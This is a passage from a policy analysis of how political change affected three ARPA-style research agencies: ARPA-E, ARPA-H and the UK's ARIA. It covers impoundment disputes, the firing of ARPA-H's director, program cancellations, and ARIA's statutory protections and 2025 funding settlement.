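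OMB's director, Russell Vought, dismissed the letter and accused GAO of judging cases by which party holds the White House. GAO's recent decisions don't fit that accusation well. In 2025 GAO found that the Department of Energy had not violated the Act when it carried out a presidential memorandum on wind energy. Some Republicans also oppose pocket rescissions, including Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee.

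The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation go ahead without deciding whether it was legal. Its brief order said the administration had made "a sufficient showing" that the Act did not allow the plaintiffs to sue, and that forcing it to spend the money seemed likely to harm its conduct of foreign affairs. The foreign affairs argument would be hard to apply to research on batteries or cancer. The argument about who can sue is more worrying for a research team, because it could leave GAO as the only party able to sue under the Act. GAO must wait 25 days before suing, so money with five days left would expire before it could file.

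ARPA-E is well protected against a pocket rescission because its research money never expires. ARPA-H is more exposed because its money does. If ARPA-H had signed awards for 85% of a $1.5 billion appropriation by the last September in which the money was available, a pocket rescission could still take the remaining $225 million. Signing awards earlier would reduce the risk, so ARPA-H's slowness in signing them is a legal weakness as well as an administrative one.

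### The constitutional argument

Vought has also argued that the Act is unconstitutional. On this view, the president's constitutional executive power includes deciding how much of an appropriation he needs to spend, so an appropriation sets only a maximum. Supporters cite earlier presidents who left money unspent, beginning with Thomas Jefferson, who told Congress in 1803 that he had not spent $50,000 it had provided for gunboats. If they are right, Congress had no authority to restrict this power in 1974, and a president could withhold ARPA-E's money at any time of year without sending Congress a message.

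Critics reply that the Constitution gives Congress control of spending and requires the president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed," and an appropriation is a law. Congress can override a president's veto of an appropriation, but the override would mean little if he could then refuse to spend the money. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items after signing a bill, even though Congress had given him that power.

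The historical examples support a narrower power than the administration wants. Jefferson explained that the gunboats had become less urgent, and he later bought improved ones. A president who achieves Congress's purpose for less money, or waits until the money is useful, is not overruling Congress. The Department of Energy withheld ARPA-E's money in 2017 because the president wanted to close the agency, and that decision belonged to Congress.

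The courts have not settled whether the Constitution lets a president withhold money that Congress has approved. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled against Nixon's withholding of water pollution funds, but it based that ruling on the wording of the water law. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* asserts that GAO, members of both parties and the courts have all agreed that the administration's actions are illegal. The Supreme Court has not gone that far, and it warned against reading its 2025 order as a final decision on the merits.

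### ARPA-E and the Department of Energy since 2025

In July 2025, GAO's *Department of Energy—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) found that the department had broken the law again, this time by delaying awards for energy improvements in schools to check whether they fitted the administration's policies. The delay resembles the 2017 review of ARPA-E's awards, but GAO reached the opposite conclusion because the department had withheld the money for policy reasons and might never resume spending it.

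*DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Department of Energy's science and energy innovation offices obligated $1.6 billion in 2025, about 2% of the money available to them. From 2017 to 2021 the rate was at least 88%. Part of the fall came under Biden, when the rate dropped below 40% because the infrastructure law of 2021 gave the offices money much faster than they could award it. The 2% estimate may also be too low, because $1.6 billion is hard to explain if it includes the Office of Science, which has a budget of about $8 billion and pays for national laboratories that stayed open.

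The department also canceled awards it had already signed. Kizer and colleagues counted 345 cancellations, worth $11.1 billion, in the administration's first year. Walton (2026) reports in *Trump’s ‘vindictive’ use of energy, other grants sparks backlash* that the department later admitted in court documents that it had chosen $7.6 billion of these grants for cancellation solely by the political identity of the recipient's state. Congress responded in the FY2026 appropriation by forbidding the department to terminate an award on the ground that it no longer serves agency priorities. This rules out one common justification for canceling signed awards but does not help teams still waiting for a signature.

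Award announcements recovered in early 2026. EFI Foundation's *Is DOE Open for Business?* (2026) found that the department's announcements in the first three months exceeded the total for 2025 by 120%. The department also said it would keep nearly 2,000 existing awards, but payment has been slower. The DOE Alumni Network, a group of former officials, calculated in *Innovation On Hold* in October that the department had paid out 1% of the money committed to those projects since April. A five-year award with even payments would pay about 10% in six months. The group opposes the cancellations, but it drew on federal spending data as well as reports from the recipients.

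These figures describe ARPA-E's parent department and do not show that ARPA-E's own awards were late. The department's staffing figures likewise do not show whether ARPA-E lost staff. GAO's *DOE Workforce*, published on November 30, 2026, reports that the department's workforce shrank by about 25% in 2025. About 3,000 employees accepted an offer to resign after a period of paid leave. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the science and energy innovation offices had lost an estimated 43% of their federal staff by October 2025. During the government shutdown that month, the department also warned staff in several offices that they might lose their jobs. Congress canceled the resulting layoff notices in November. *One Year into the Trump Administration* (Wu and Smith, 2026) does not list ARPA-E among the offices that were warned.

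ARPA-E's planned staffing has hardly changed. The department's budget justification lists the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in FY2025 and 63 in both FY2026 and FY2027. All four lost positions were for people on loan from outside the federal government, an arrangement ARPA-E uses to hire some of its program managers. These are budget figures, so they don't show how many people left during 2025. But the agency kept its full $40 million for staff and running costs in FY2026, while its research money fell from $420 million to $310 million. An administration trying to close ARPA-E by driving out its staff would probably have cut the money for staff and running costs too.

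## Replacing the director and redirecting the programs at ARPA-H

ARPA-H has kept its budget far better than ARPA-E. Congress gave it $1.5 billion in each year from FY2023 to FY2026, although the second Trump administration had requested $945 million for FY2026. But the administration fired the agency's director, canceled some of its research and tied its work to a new political agenda, none of which needed a vote in Congress.

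### A steady budget

| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | $6.5 billion (Biden) | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| FY2023 | $5 billion (Biden) | $2.75 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| FY2024 | $2.5 billion (Biden) | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| FY2025 | $1.5 billion (Biden) | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
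| FY2026 | $945 million (Trump) | $945 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| FY2027 | $945 million (Trump) | $1.5 billion | Committee released its bill on November 16, 2026 | Not settled by December 1, 2026 |

The figures come from ARPA-H's FY2027 budget justification, except the House figure for that year, which comes from the Clinical Research Forum, an association of academic research centers.

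The House twice proposed cutting ARPA-H by two-thirds, then proposed the president's requested amount for FY2026. In all three years, the final amount matched the Senate's figure. The FY2025 match proves little, because Congress never agreed on new spending bills that year and mostly extended the previous year's amounts. But the Senate proposed $1.5 billion both under Democratic control and after Republicans took over in January 2025. ARPA-E fared worse in FY2026, when Congress adopted the House's lower figure.

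ARPA-H may have done better because its money comes in the same bill as the NIH's. The president wanted to cut the NIH by $18 billion for FY2026, but Congress refused and provided $47.2 billion, according to the Association of American Universities. ARPA-H's budget is about 3% of that, and legislators defending medical research in general had little reason to single it out.

The House has changed its position for FY2027. Its health subcommittee approved the spending bill on June 5, 2026, by a party-line vote of 10 to 7, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*. House Republicans kept ARPA-H's funding flat, $555 million above their own president's request, in the same season they voted to cut ARPA-E to $300 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its health bill in November. In *Congress' latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME*,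 Ladyzhets (2026) expected negotiations to run into January, when the newly elected Congress takes office.

If inflation ran at 3% a year, the $1.5 billion budget for FY2026 bought 8% to 9% less research than the same amount did in FY2023.

Congress provides ARPA-H with three times the $500 million a year that the law authorizes. It can do this because an appropriation is itself a law, and a later law can provide more than an earlier one envisaged. House and Senate rules discourage spending above the authorized amount, but they apply only if a member objects, and each chamber can waive its own rules. Once the president has signed the appropriation, the agency can normally use all of it. The low authorization is still a political weakness, because a legislator who wants a smaller agency can present $500 million as the amount Congress originally thought sufficient. The House proposed exactly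 that amount for FY2024 and FY2025.

Under the administration's $945 million request, ARPA-H planned to keep the equivalent of 132 full-time employees in FY2027, the same as in FY2026, and pay costs would stay at about $42 million. Other spending, mostly on research awards and contracts, would fall by 38%. The plan to maintain staffing suggests that the administration did not want to eliminate the agency.

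### Three leaders in one year

Renee Wegrzyn, ARPA-H's first director, announced on February 14, 2025, that she had lost her job, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director removed by Trump administration*. She had served about two and a half years of a four-year term.

The firing coincided with mass dismissals across the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ARPA-H's parent department. The dismissals mainly affected probationary employees, who are recent hires with few job protections. Inside Health Policy's *HHS agencies begin layoffs affecting thousands of probationary staff* noted that most ARPA-H employees would count as probationary because the agency was less than three years old. ARPA-H still averaged 134 full-time equivalents over FY2025, so the dismissals cannot have emptied it.

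An HHS spokesperson explained Wegrzyn's removal by saying the department wanted the agency's leadership to fit President Trump's priorities, Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback* reported. The department did not accuse her of poor work, and her removal was not simply part of a general staff cut.

The director's four-year term did not protect her from dismissal. A fixed term sets the latest date an appointment can end, but it prevents a president from ending the appointment sooner only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. Congress could try to add such a limit for ARPA-H, but this would make the director harder for voters to hold to account.

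Jason Roos then ran the agency as acting director for about eight months. An acting director can keep existing programs going, but starting new ones is harder. Each program needs the director's approval and then several years of support, and program managers can't be sure the next director will honor an acting director's approval. This may be part of the reason ARPA-H was so slow to obligate its FY2025 money. The agency has published no comparable rate for earlier years, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the vacancy and how much was normal for the agency.

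In October 2025 the president appointed Alicia Jackson director of ARPA-H. She had founded Evernow, a women's health company, and had earlier been deputy director of DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, according to BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head*. Wegrzyn, whom she replaced, had also worked at DARPA. The administration did not insist on that kind of background at every research agency. *New Leadership of ARPA-H and ONR* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, reported that a former adviser to the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, would lead the Office of Naval Research.

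Jackson has defended the ARPA model to Congress, calling such agencies "contrarian by nature" and promising to back ideas that expert consensus rejects. Her appointment suggests that the administration wanted a working ARPA-style agency with different aims. Changing those aims was easier because ARPA-H was 23 program managers short of its target in FY2025, so she could fill those posts with people she chose without dismissing anyone.

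### Canceled research, layoffs and a resignation

The largest reported cancellation is also the least well documented. BioSpace relayed a Politico report, based on eight anonymous sources, that ARPA-H had canceled about $150 million of research in August 2025. HHS responded on the record by referring to "Administration priorities" and did not dispute that it was making choices of this kind. The amount rests on sources whom outsiders cannot question, although there were eight of them.

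If the figure is right, the canceled work amounted to a tenth of one year's appropriation and roughly 5% of the more than $3 billion ARPA-H had put into research by early 2026. That is a small share for the agency, but it could be all of the affected teams' work.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations* that the agency terminated three programs in 2025, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care. The firm does not name the programs or say what they cost. They may account for some or all of the $150 million, so adding the two reports together could count the same closures twice.

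In its budget justification from 2026, ARPA-H still highlights two hospital cybersecurity efforts, DIGIHEALS and UPGRADE. A DIGIHEALS prototype brought a 20-bed emergency department back online 34 minutes after a ransomware attack, and the agency expected larger demonstrations in 2026. The terminated cybersecurity program could be a different one, or the agency could have ended part of this work while taking credit for the rest, but the two accounts don't establish which.

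ARPA-H's head of data, who had joined in April 2023 after a long federal career, left in 2025 because he disagreed with the administration's cancellation of contracts for mRNA vaccines. These vaccines, which include several Covid-19 vaccines, carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus. His departure shows that redirection can cause losses that don't appear in any list of terminated programs, because a policy made elsewhere in the department can drive experienced people out of an agency whose budget is intact.

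ARPA-H dismissed at least 15 employees, about 11% of its staff, in the week of February 3, 2026, the day the president signed the law giving the agency its full $1.5 billion. Four days before the signing, ARPA-H had told the organization running its investor hub in Massachusetts to stop most of its work, according to GBH's *Feds plan to close ARPA-H hub in Cambridge* (2026). A budget cut cannot have forced the layoffs, since the appropriation was the same as the year before. The agency planned for 132 full-time equivalents in FY2026, which implies that it meant to refill most of the posts, presumably with people suited to its new priorities.

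### New priorities and old programs

ARPA-H initially emphasized cancer and hard medical problems that companies had no commercial reason to solve. It grouped its work under four broad headings: Health Science Futures, Scalable Solutions, Proactive Health and Resilient Systems. None of the headings mentions a disease or a political program, and almost any medical research would fit under one of them.

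The FY2027 budget justification has a much more political purpose. It presents ARPA-H as a way to advance the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which centers on chronic disease. Its five headings are chronic disease, American manufacturing and rural access, healthy well-being, health care security and efficiency, and American leadership in frontier technologies. Four of them resemble the old headings with new names. Chronic disease is the main addition, and the manufacturing heading now includes an "America First" argument for producing medicines in the United States.

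ARPA-H describes its program managers in two different ways in the same document. It writes that they define the problems themselves, free of preordained requirements, and also that they design programs "that align with administration priorities in health and biotech." Both can be true if the administration's priorities are broad enough, but the second description suggests that a candidate with an excellent idea outside those priorities might not be able to pursue it at the agency.

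| Status | Programs and their aims |
|---|---|
| Continuing from the Biden years | THEA (whole-eye transplants), NITRO (regrowing damaged joints), MATRIX (finding new uses for existing drugs), PROSPR (extending healthy life, launched in December 2024) |
| Begun under Trump | EVIDENT (predicting which mental health treatment will work), ADVOCATE (AI agents for heart care), BIOGAMI (AI-designed proteins for brain disease), Delphi (sensors that track signals such as hormones), a low-cost radiotherapy program |
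| Planned for FY2027 | Preventing viral illnesses that lead to chronic disease, cheaper and faster clinical trials, replacing or rejuvenating organs |
| Reported as ended in 2025 | Programs on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care |

By 2026, ARPA-H was starting and funding programs. Delphi and the radiotherapy program both started in March 2026, according to Research!America's *ARPA H Health Innovation Projects and Initiatives* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*, reported that ARPA-H announced ADVOCATE in January 2026 and had committed $62 million to it by September. Eight months from announcement to award is within the agency's usual schedule. The agency also chose teams in January to print organs on demand, and later in the year to make genetic medicines to order.

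Much of the change in priorities is relabeling. ARPA-H lists ADVOCATE under chronic disease and under manufacturing and rural access, and it lists BIOGAMI under both chronic disease and frontier technologies. The agency now presents PROSPR, which the Biden administration launched, as an example of the MAHA goal of keeping people from becoming patients. A skilled agency can protect good research this way, as Chris Fall advised ARPA-E to do in 2018, but only if it can plausibly describe the research in the new terms. Eye transplants fit under American leadership in frontier technologies, but a vaccine program, even one with good results, would have been harder to place in 2025.

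The new headings affect future programs more than existing ones. ARPA-H told Congress that $945 million would sustain current efforts and pay for initial work on ideas from the MAHA Commission, the body that Trump set up to study chronic disease. When the budget is tight, continuing programs and new political priorities compete for the same money. Congress kept the budget at $1.5 billion, which allowed Jackson to start new programs without stopping as many old ones.

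### Elected governments and long research

There is a good democratic case for the administration's decision to replace ARPA-H's director and redirect its programs. ARPA-H spends public money, and voters chose a president who had promised to change health policy. A director appointed by one president has no special right to bind the next president. The new emphasis on chronic disease is also defensible, since about 60% of Americans have a chronic disease and ARPA-H puts the yearly cost of such diseases at roughly $4.5 trillion. The old emphasis was political too. Biden tied ARPA-H to his Cancer Moonshot, and an arthritis researcher could have objected to that just as fairly. Congress also gave the director wide discretion instead of listing diseases in the law.

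The objection to redirecting programs is that research takes longer than a presidential term, and teams build laboratories and hire people in reliance on a government's promise. If a new administration breaks that promise, the public loses results it has partly paid for. Some future applicants will then ask for more money in advance, and others will choose projects they can finish before the next election, which is the safe research that ARPA-style agencies exist to avoid.

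These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. The democratic case is strong for choosing new programs but much weaker for canceling programs already under way, because a government can redirect an ARPA-style agency quite quickly without canceling anything. If programs last four years on average and start at evenly spaced times, a quarter of them end each year. A new director who cancels none, and picks every replacement to suit the new government, will have replaced half the portfolio after two years and three-quarters after three. Congress provides ARPA-H with about $150 million every five weeks, so the administration gained little freedom by taking the reported $150 million from running projects.

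DARPA's own principle that money already spent shouldn't influence a decision is correct. Supporters of cancellation could cite it, but it often favors finishing the work. Suppose a program costs $60 million in total and the agency has spent $40 million. The government must decide whether the expected result is worth another $20 million. A new program with an equally valuable result would cost the full $60 million. To justify redirecting the last $20 million, the new government would have to expect about three times as much benefit per dollar from the replacement as from an ordinary new program of that quality. A director should end programs bad enough to fail this test, but a preference for working on another disease would rarely be sufficient reason to cancel one.

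The administration was entitled to appoint Jackson and to ask her for programs on chronic disease. The August 2025 cancellations are much harder to defend, unless the teams were already failing.

### Missed milestones and political decisions

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the programs were failing. A manager who stops a team for missing a milestone is judging its results against an agreed target, and can give the money to a competitor working on the same problem. A political cancellation is based on an opinion about the problem itself, so it can stop every team at once, including teams that met every target, and the money leaves the field.

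Canceling a program reduces its chance of success far more than stopping a struggling team within it, even when both decisions look ruthless. If a program has four teams, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If one team then misses a milestone and its chance drops to 5%, the program's chance drops to 67%. Stopping that team lowers the program's chance only to 66%, and the money saved may raise the other teams' chances. If a new director cancels the whole program, its chance is zero.

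Researchers also learn different lessons from the two kinds of decision. A team can lower its risk of missing a milestone by working better or by making more careful promises, but the only thing it can do about an election is choose a subject that both parties like.

However, each decision is recorded as a terminated award. The milestones are set in negotiated agreements that the public rarely sees. ARPA-H must give reasons in its yearly report to Congress, but it writes that report itself. Legislators also have trouble getting answers. When ARPA-H moved to close its Massachusetts hub, members of Congress had to write to the administration to ask for a clear justification, according to Capitol Releases.

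Even someone who could read every milestone would find some results hard to judge. ARPA-H's HEART project aims to print a working human heart in under an hour. So far the team has printed a full-sized heart structure in four hours, but it doesn't yet work. The agency reports this as an accomplishment, and it may well be a remarkable one. A director who wanted the money for something else could describe the same result as four times too slow.

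A stop that comes at a scheduled review and affects one team out of several is probably technical, especially if the money stays with that team's competitors. If a whole program ends between reviews, shortly after a change of leadership, politics is the likelier cause. The official explanation is also evidence. HHS's reply about the August 2025 cancellations suggests politics, because a department that had stopped teams for poor results would have had good reason to say so. A political cancellation presented as a technical one is harder for an outsider to detect, because an official who wants to end an unwelcome program can look for a missed milestone, and a portfolio of projects chosen for their difficulty will usually contain one.

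## ARIA's ten-year legal protection and its funding after the 2024 election

British ministers have less direct control over ARIA than a US president has over ARPA-H. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, they can dismiss ARIA's chief executive only on national security grounds, and they cannot dissolve the agency before February 2032. But the Act does not guarantee funding. When Labour won the July 2024 election, ARIA had a budget only until March 2026. The new government could have let the agency decline by withholding further money, but it gave ARIA more, even though Labour's opponents had created it.

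### A Conservative agency without its founders

ARIA began with Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, who had argued for years that Britain should copy the early ARPA. He told a House of Commons committee in March 2021 that creating such an agency had been one of his conditions for joining Johnson's government in 2019. The Conservatives promised it in their 2019 manifesto, and the March 2020 Budget committed £800 million to it. Cummings left the government in November 2020, before ministers had introduced the bill to create the agency, and Johnson left office in September 2022. ARIA opened in January 2023, after both of its main backers had gone.

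In its 2021 policy statement, the UK government decided to keep ARIA outside UKRI so that the new agency could approve projects faster than UKRI's rules allowed. This gave ARIA more freedom but fewer natural allies. Few British universities had reason to defend an agency that had not yet funded them. ARPA-H, by contrast, shares a spending bill and many defenders with the much larger NIH.

### What ministers can do under the Act

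The UK's ARIA Act gives most of the government's powers over the agency to "the Secretary of State," meaning the cabinet minister responsible for it.

| Action | Who decides | Limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolve ARIA by regulation | Minister, with the approval of both Houses | Not before February 25, 2032 |
| Reduce or stop ARIA's grant | Minister | None |
| Attach conditions to the grant | Minister | None stated |
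| Direct what ARIA does | Minister | Only for national security |
| Remove the chief executive | Minister | Only for national security |
| Remove the chair | Minister | Any grounds the minister "considers appropriate" |
| Appoint later chief executives | Chair, with the minister's consent | Minister can refuse only for national security |

ARIA's chief executive is well protected from a direct dismissal like Renee Wegrzyn's at ARPA-H, but a minister can remove the chair, appoint a new one and leave the new chair to find a different chief executive. This would probably take months, giving Parliament time to notice. A minister can also wait, since a chief executive's term lasts five years at most and nobody can serve more than two terms.

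Ministers also have power over ARIA's pay. A minister can block the appointment of a chief executive only on national security grounds, but the Act sets no such limit on refusing consent to the chief executive's salary. ARIA also needs the minister's consent for the pay of its other staff, including the program directors it has to attract from companies and universities. A minister who wanted to weaken ARIA could do a lot of damage by insisting on ordinary civil service salaries.

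ARIA's freedom to choose its own research depends partly on a promise the government made in 2021. The Act gives ministers no general power to overrule ARIA's choices, but it does not stop them from attaching conditions to the grant that favor one field over another. Requiring ARIA to spend half the money on defense technology, for example, would break the promise but might be legal, although a court could object if conditions defeated the purpose of the Act.

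Ministers do not seem to have tried this. Matt Clifford, ARIA's first chair, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on November 12, 2024, that officials and ministers had respected both the letter and the spirit of the Act before and after the election (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He had reason to be tactful, because he was about to ask the same ministers for money.

The Act permits ARIA to take very high risks but does not require it to, although Clifford also told the peers that Parliament had mandated such risks, and ARIA's annual reports use similar language. Under the Act, ARIA "may give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure. A cautious chief executive could therefore fund only safe projects without breaking the Act, but the clause is still useful because ARIA can cite it when an auditor or a legislator asks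 why so many projects failed.

### Freedom of information

People cannot use the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to demand documents from ARIA, because Parliament left it off the list of public bodies the Act covers. The government's reason in 2021 was that ARIA would be small, with little capacity for paperwork. A minister could add ARIA to the list by order, so this exemption is less secure than the bar on dissolution.

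The exemption from freedom of information law protects ARIA from regular stories about failed projects, but it also gives critics a fair complaint, because ARIA spends public money on contentious subjects, including ways to cool the climate artificially. ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information under separate regulations. When peers questioned its transparency in July 2025, the reply recorded in Hansard's *ARIA* (2025) was that it complied with those regulations and published its responses. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, argued that ARIA publishes its plans for each program anyway because outside criticism improves them. However, publishing plans doesn't test an agency's openness in the way that releasing awkward emails would, because plans are easier to disclose.

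### The ten-year bar and its gaps

The Act forbids ministers to dissolve ARIA by regulation "within ten years after the date on which this Act is passed." The *Explanatory Notes* (2022) to the Act give that date as February 24, 2022, so a minister could first make the regulations on February 25, 2032. At the November 2024 hearing, Lord Drayson, a former science minister, spoke of a ten-year parliamentary review in 2033. However, the Act doesn't require a review, and 2033 is ten years after ARIA opened rather than ten years after the Act passed.

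Even after the ten years end, a minister must consult ARIA before making regulations to dissolve it, and the House of Lords has the legal power to block them. The Lords seldom rejects regulations, but the Commons cannot override a rejection.

The bar applies only to dissolution by regulation. Parliament can repeal the Act at any time, and if the Lords objected, the Commons could usually pass the repeal without them after about a year. A government with a majority could therefore abolish ARIA long before 2032. The bar makes abolition slower and more public, because a minister has to find time for a bill and defend it in debate. Many ministers would decide that this wasn't worth the trouble for an agency that receives about one percent of public research spending.

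Cutting ARIA's funding is much easier. The Act says that the minister "may make grants to ARIA," so he can make small ones or none. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) shows that the agency spent £14.1 million that year on staff and running costs. A yearly grant of that size would keep ARIA legally in existence and its offices open until 2032, but would not pay for any research. The Act also allows ARIA to borrow and to accept gifts, but a lender or donor seems unlikely to replace hundreds of millions of pounds.

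### Annual and multi-year budgets

A spending review covers several years, so ARIA can plan further ahead than ARPA-E or ARPA-H and has to defend its funding less often. Its department decides how much of each settlement ARIA receives.

Suppose a government has a 15% chance of severely cutting an agency's budget each time it sets one. The chance of at least one severe cut is 48% over four separate yearly decisions, compared with 15% for a single decision covering all four years. The real advantage of a four-year decision is smaller because a British settlement is only a plan. Parliament still votes the money each year, and a chancellor who needs savings can reopen the figures. The Labour government also intended to hold a new review every two years, which would let it revise the later years of each settlement.

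Long funding settlements have a drawback for an agency that falls behind schedule. Unlike ARPA-E, whose research money does not expire, ARIA cannot automatically carry unspent money into the next year. It has to forecast its spending for each year and keep as close to the forecast as it can. In 2024–25 it spent £30.7 million against a target of £27.6 million, about 11% over.

This mattered a great deal for the original £800 million, because ARIA could not simply draw on it until it ran out. ARIA opened later than the government had planned and spent about £39 million, or 5% of the total, over its first two full financial years. In its 2024–25 report, ARIA acknowledged that its funding no longer matched the original business case and that future spending reviews would have to reconsider it. By then, a Labour government was conducting those reviews.

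### The uncertainty after July 2024

Labour did not oppose the idea of ARIA when the bill went through Parliament in 2021, but it wanted the agency to have a defined mission, such as climate change, and to answer freedom-of-information requests. Chi Onwurah, then Labour's science spokesperson, led these arguments in the Commons. In office, Labour did not give ARIA a defined mission, and the agency was still exempt from freedom-of-information requests in September 2025.

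Even so, ARIA had reason to worry. In August 2024 the new government withdrew £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced but, it said, never funded, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. ARIA was safer because it had an allocation and a statute. But within a month of taking office Labour had shown that it was willing to drop its predecessor's science plans, and it was about to review every department's budget.

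ARIA had also committed more money to research than its confirmed budget could cover. By the end of March 2025 it had signed research funding agreements worth £295 million, most of them for work over several years. It had spent at most about £25 million on research by then, leaving at least £270 million to pay. Its allocation for 2025–26, the last year with a confirmed budget, was £183.7 million, so at least £86 million would have to come from later budgets that had not yet been set.

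ARIA could hardly have avoided committing money beyond its confirmed budget. Its programs run for three to five years and it had only one year of confirmed funding, so the alternative was to stop launching programs. The commitments may have helped ARIA, since a government that wanted to cut it would have had to break agreements with universities and companies or keep paying for them.

At the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee hearing, Drayson asked Clifford how ARIA would secure more money when its funding ran out in 2026. Clifford agreed that this was one of ARIA's main challenges and said the coming spending review would be really important. He said it helped that several parties had supported ARIA from the start, and that the new science minister, Patrick Vallance, had been one of its first board members. Vallance had left the board on July 16, 2024, to join the government.

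Clifford also wanted politicians to accept early that most programs might miss their goals, so that nobody would treat the first failed program as proof that the agency had failed. He told the peers he would be comfortable if all but one of the first seven programs fell short.

Drayson was less worried that ARIA would fail than that companies abroad would profit from its successes, as he argued they often do from British discoveries. He asked how ARIA could promise the Treasury economic growth. Clifford replied that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and that the rest goes to the people who use their inventions. A new treatment for brain disease would help British patients even if an American company sold it. Drayson told Clifford and Gur that he was not convinced. Clifford's answer is strong economically, but a finance minister can count the jobs in a British company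 much more easily than the gains of millions of patients.

### What the 2025 spending review gave ARIA

In June 2025 the government announced that ARIA would receive at least £1 billion over the spending review period, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. Onwurah, by then chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described it as £1 billion over five years in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). £1 billion is £250 million a year over four years, or £200 million a year over five. Four years is probably right, because the review set capital budgets for 2026–27 to 2029–30 and the government counts nearly all of ARIA's spending as capital.

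The guaranteed minimum of £250 million a year is about eight times the £30.7 million that ARIA spent in 2024–25. It is 25% higher than the Conservatives' plan to spend £800 million over about four years, or about £200 million a year. British consumer prices rose by slightly more than 25% between the March 2020 Budget and the June 2025 review, so in real terms Labour's minimum was roughly what Johnson's government had promised.

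Later plans raise ARIA's budget to £400 million a year by 2029–30. Some accounts of this rise put the 2025–26 budget at £220 million, but DSIT's budget for that year gives £183.7 million, which sector groups round to £184 million. The figures probably come from different stages of planning. ARIA regularly revises its spending forecast, and its late start had already disrupted the original schedule. The increase ministers can report depends on the baseline, since a rise to £400 million is 82% from £220 million and 118% from £183.7 million.

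If the budget rises in equal steps from £220 million, ARIA will receive about £1.33 billion over the four years. If it rises from £183.7 million instead, ARIA will receive about £1.28 billion. Both totals are well above the £1 billion minimum, so a future chancellor could cut the difference and still keep the government's original promise.

Labour's 2024 manifesto had offered key research institutions ten-year budgets, but ARIA's settlement covers less than half that period. Still, Gur told the Commons committee in September 2025 that the review had given the agency a clear enough view of its funding to make this a good time to hand over to a new chief executive.

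### Why Labour paid for a Conservative agency

The simplest explanation is that Labour wanted economic growth and thought research would produce it. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on November 5, 2024, that the chancellor had raised public research spending to a record of more than £20 billion despite difficult choices elsewhere. His department's research budget had risen by 8.5% in real terms. ARIA presented itself as part of the same effort, reporting that more than 40% of its funding by value went to companies and that it had helped create eight British startups.

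ARIA's funding is set to grow faster than public research spending as a whole. The 2025 review planned £86 billion of public research spending over four years, an average of £21.5 billion a year, which is at most 7.5% more than the figure Kyle gave. ARIA's guaranteed minimum averages 36% more than its £183.7 million for 2025–26. Ministers must therefore have wanted this agency in particular to grow, although part of the increase only brought it up to the size the Conservatives had planned.

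ARIA also had well-placed supporters. Vallance knew the agency from the inside and was science minister while the government prepared the review. Clifford had represented Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, at the 2023 AI safety summit, and then led work on a plan for AI under Labour. He told the Lords that these relationships gave him credibility when he made ARIA's case. Such connections probably did much to protect ARIA, but this protection is fragile because it depends on particular people staying in their roles.

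It also helped ARIA that Labour had never campaigned to close it, so the party could keep the agency without an embarrassing reversal. A Labour minister could even argue that ARIA served the party's own aims, since it had programs on climate tipping points and treatments for brain disorders. Safeguarded AI, one of ARIA's first seven programs, works on mathematical guarantees for the safety of AI systems.

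Scientific success explains very little about ARIA's funding after the election. The agency's first program projects began in July 2024, less than a year before the review, and no program had finished, so ministers were judging ARIA on the people it had hired and the interest it had attracted. The timing was lucky because most of the failures that Clifford had warned about had yet to happen. At the next review, ministers will have more results to judge, including more bad ones.

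The ten-year bar on closing ARIA cannot have been decisive, because ministers could have deprived the agency of funds without changing the law. The bar may have made a quick closure less attractive in the summer of 2024, when the new government was looking for savings. A minister would have needed a new Act to close an agency that was then spending about £30 million a year.

### A new chief executive and a larger agency

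Gur announced his departure in 2025, and 330 people applied to replace him. ARIA chose Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, and she took over in February 2026. Ministers had appointed Gur, as the Act required for the first chief executive, but the chair was responsible for choosing Fisher. Her appointment was the first test of this arrangement, which is meant to keep politics out of the job, and her background suggests that it worked.

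ARIA grew quickly, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). By March 2026 it had 15 programs and 86 staff, up from 53 staff a year earlier, and by July it had committed more than £500 million. It had also changed some of its early work, redirecting part of Safeguarded AI and doubling its investment in cheaper AI hardware. ARIA's leaders attributed these changes to the speed of progress in AI, and no minister appears to have ordered them.

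### A new prime minister and a vacant chair

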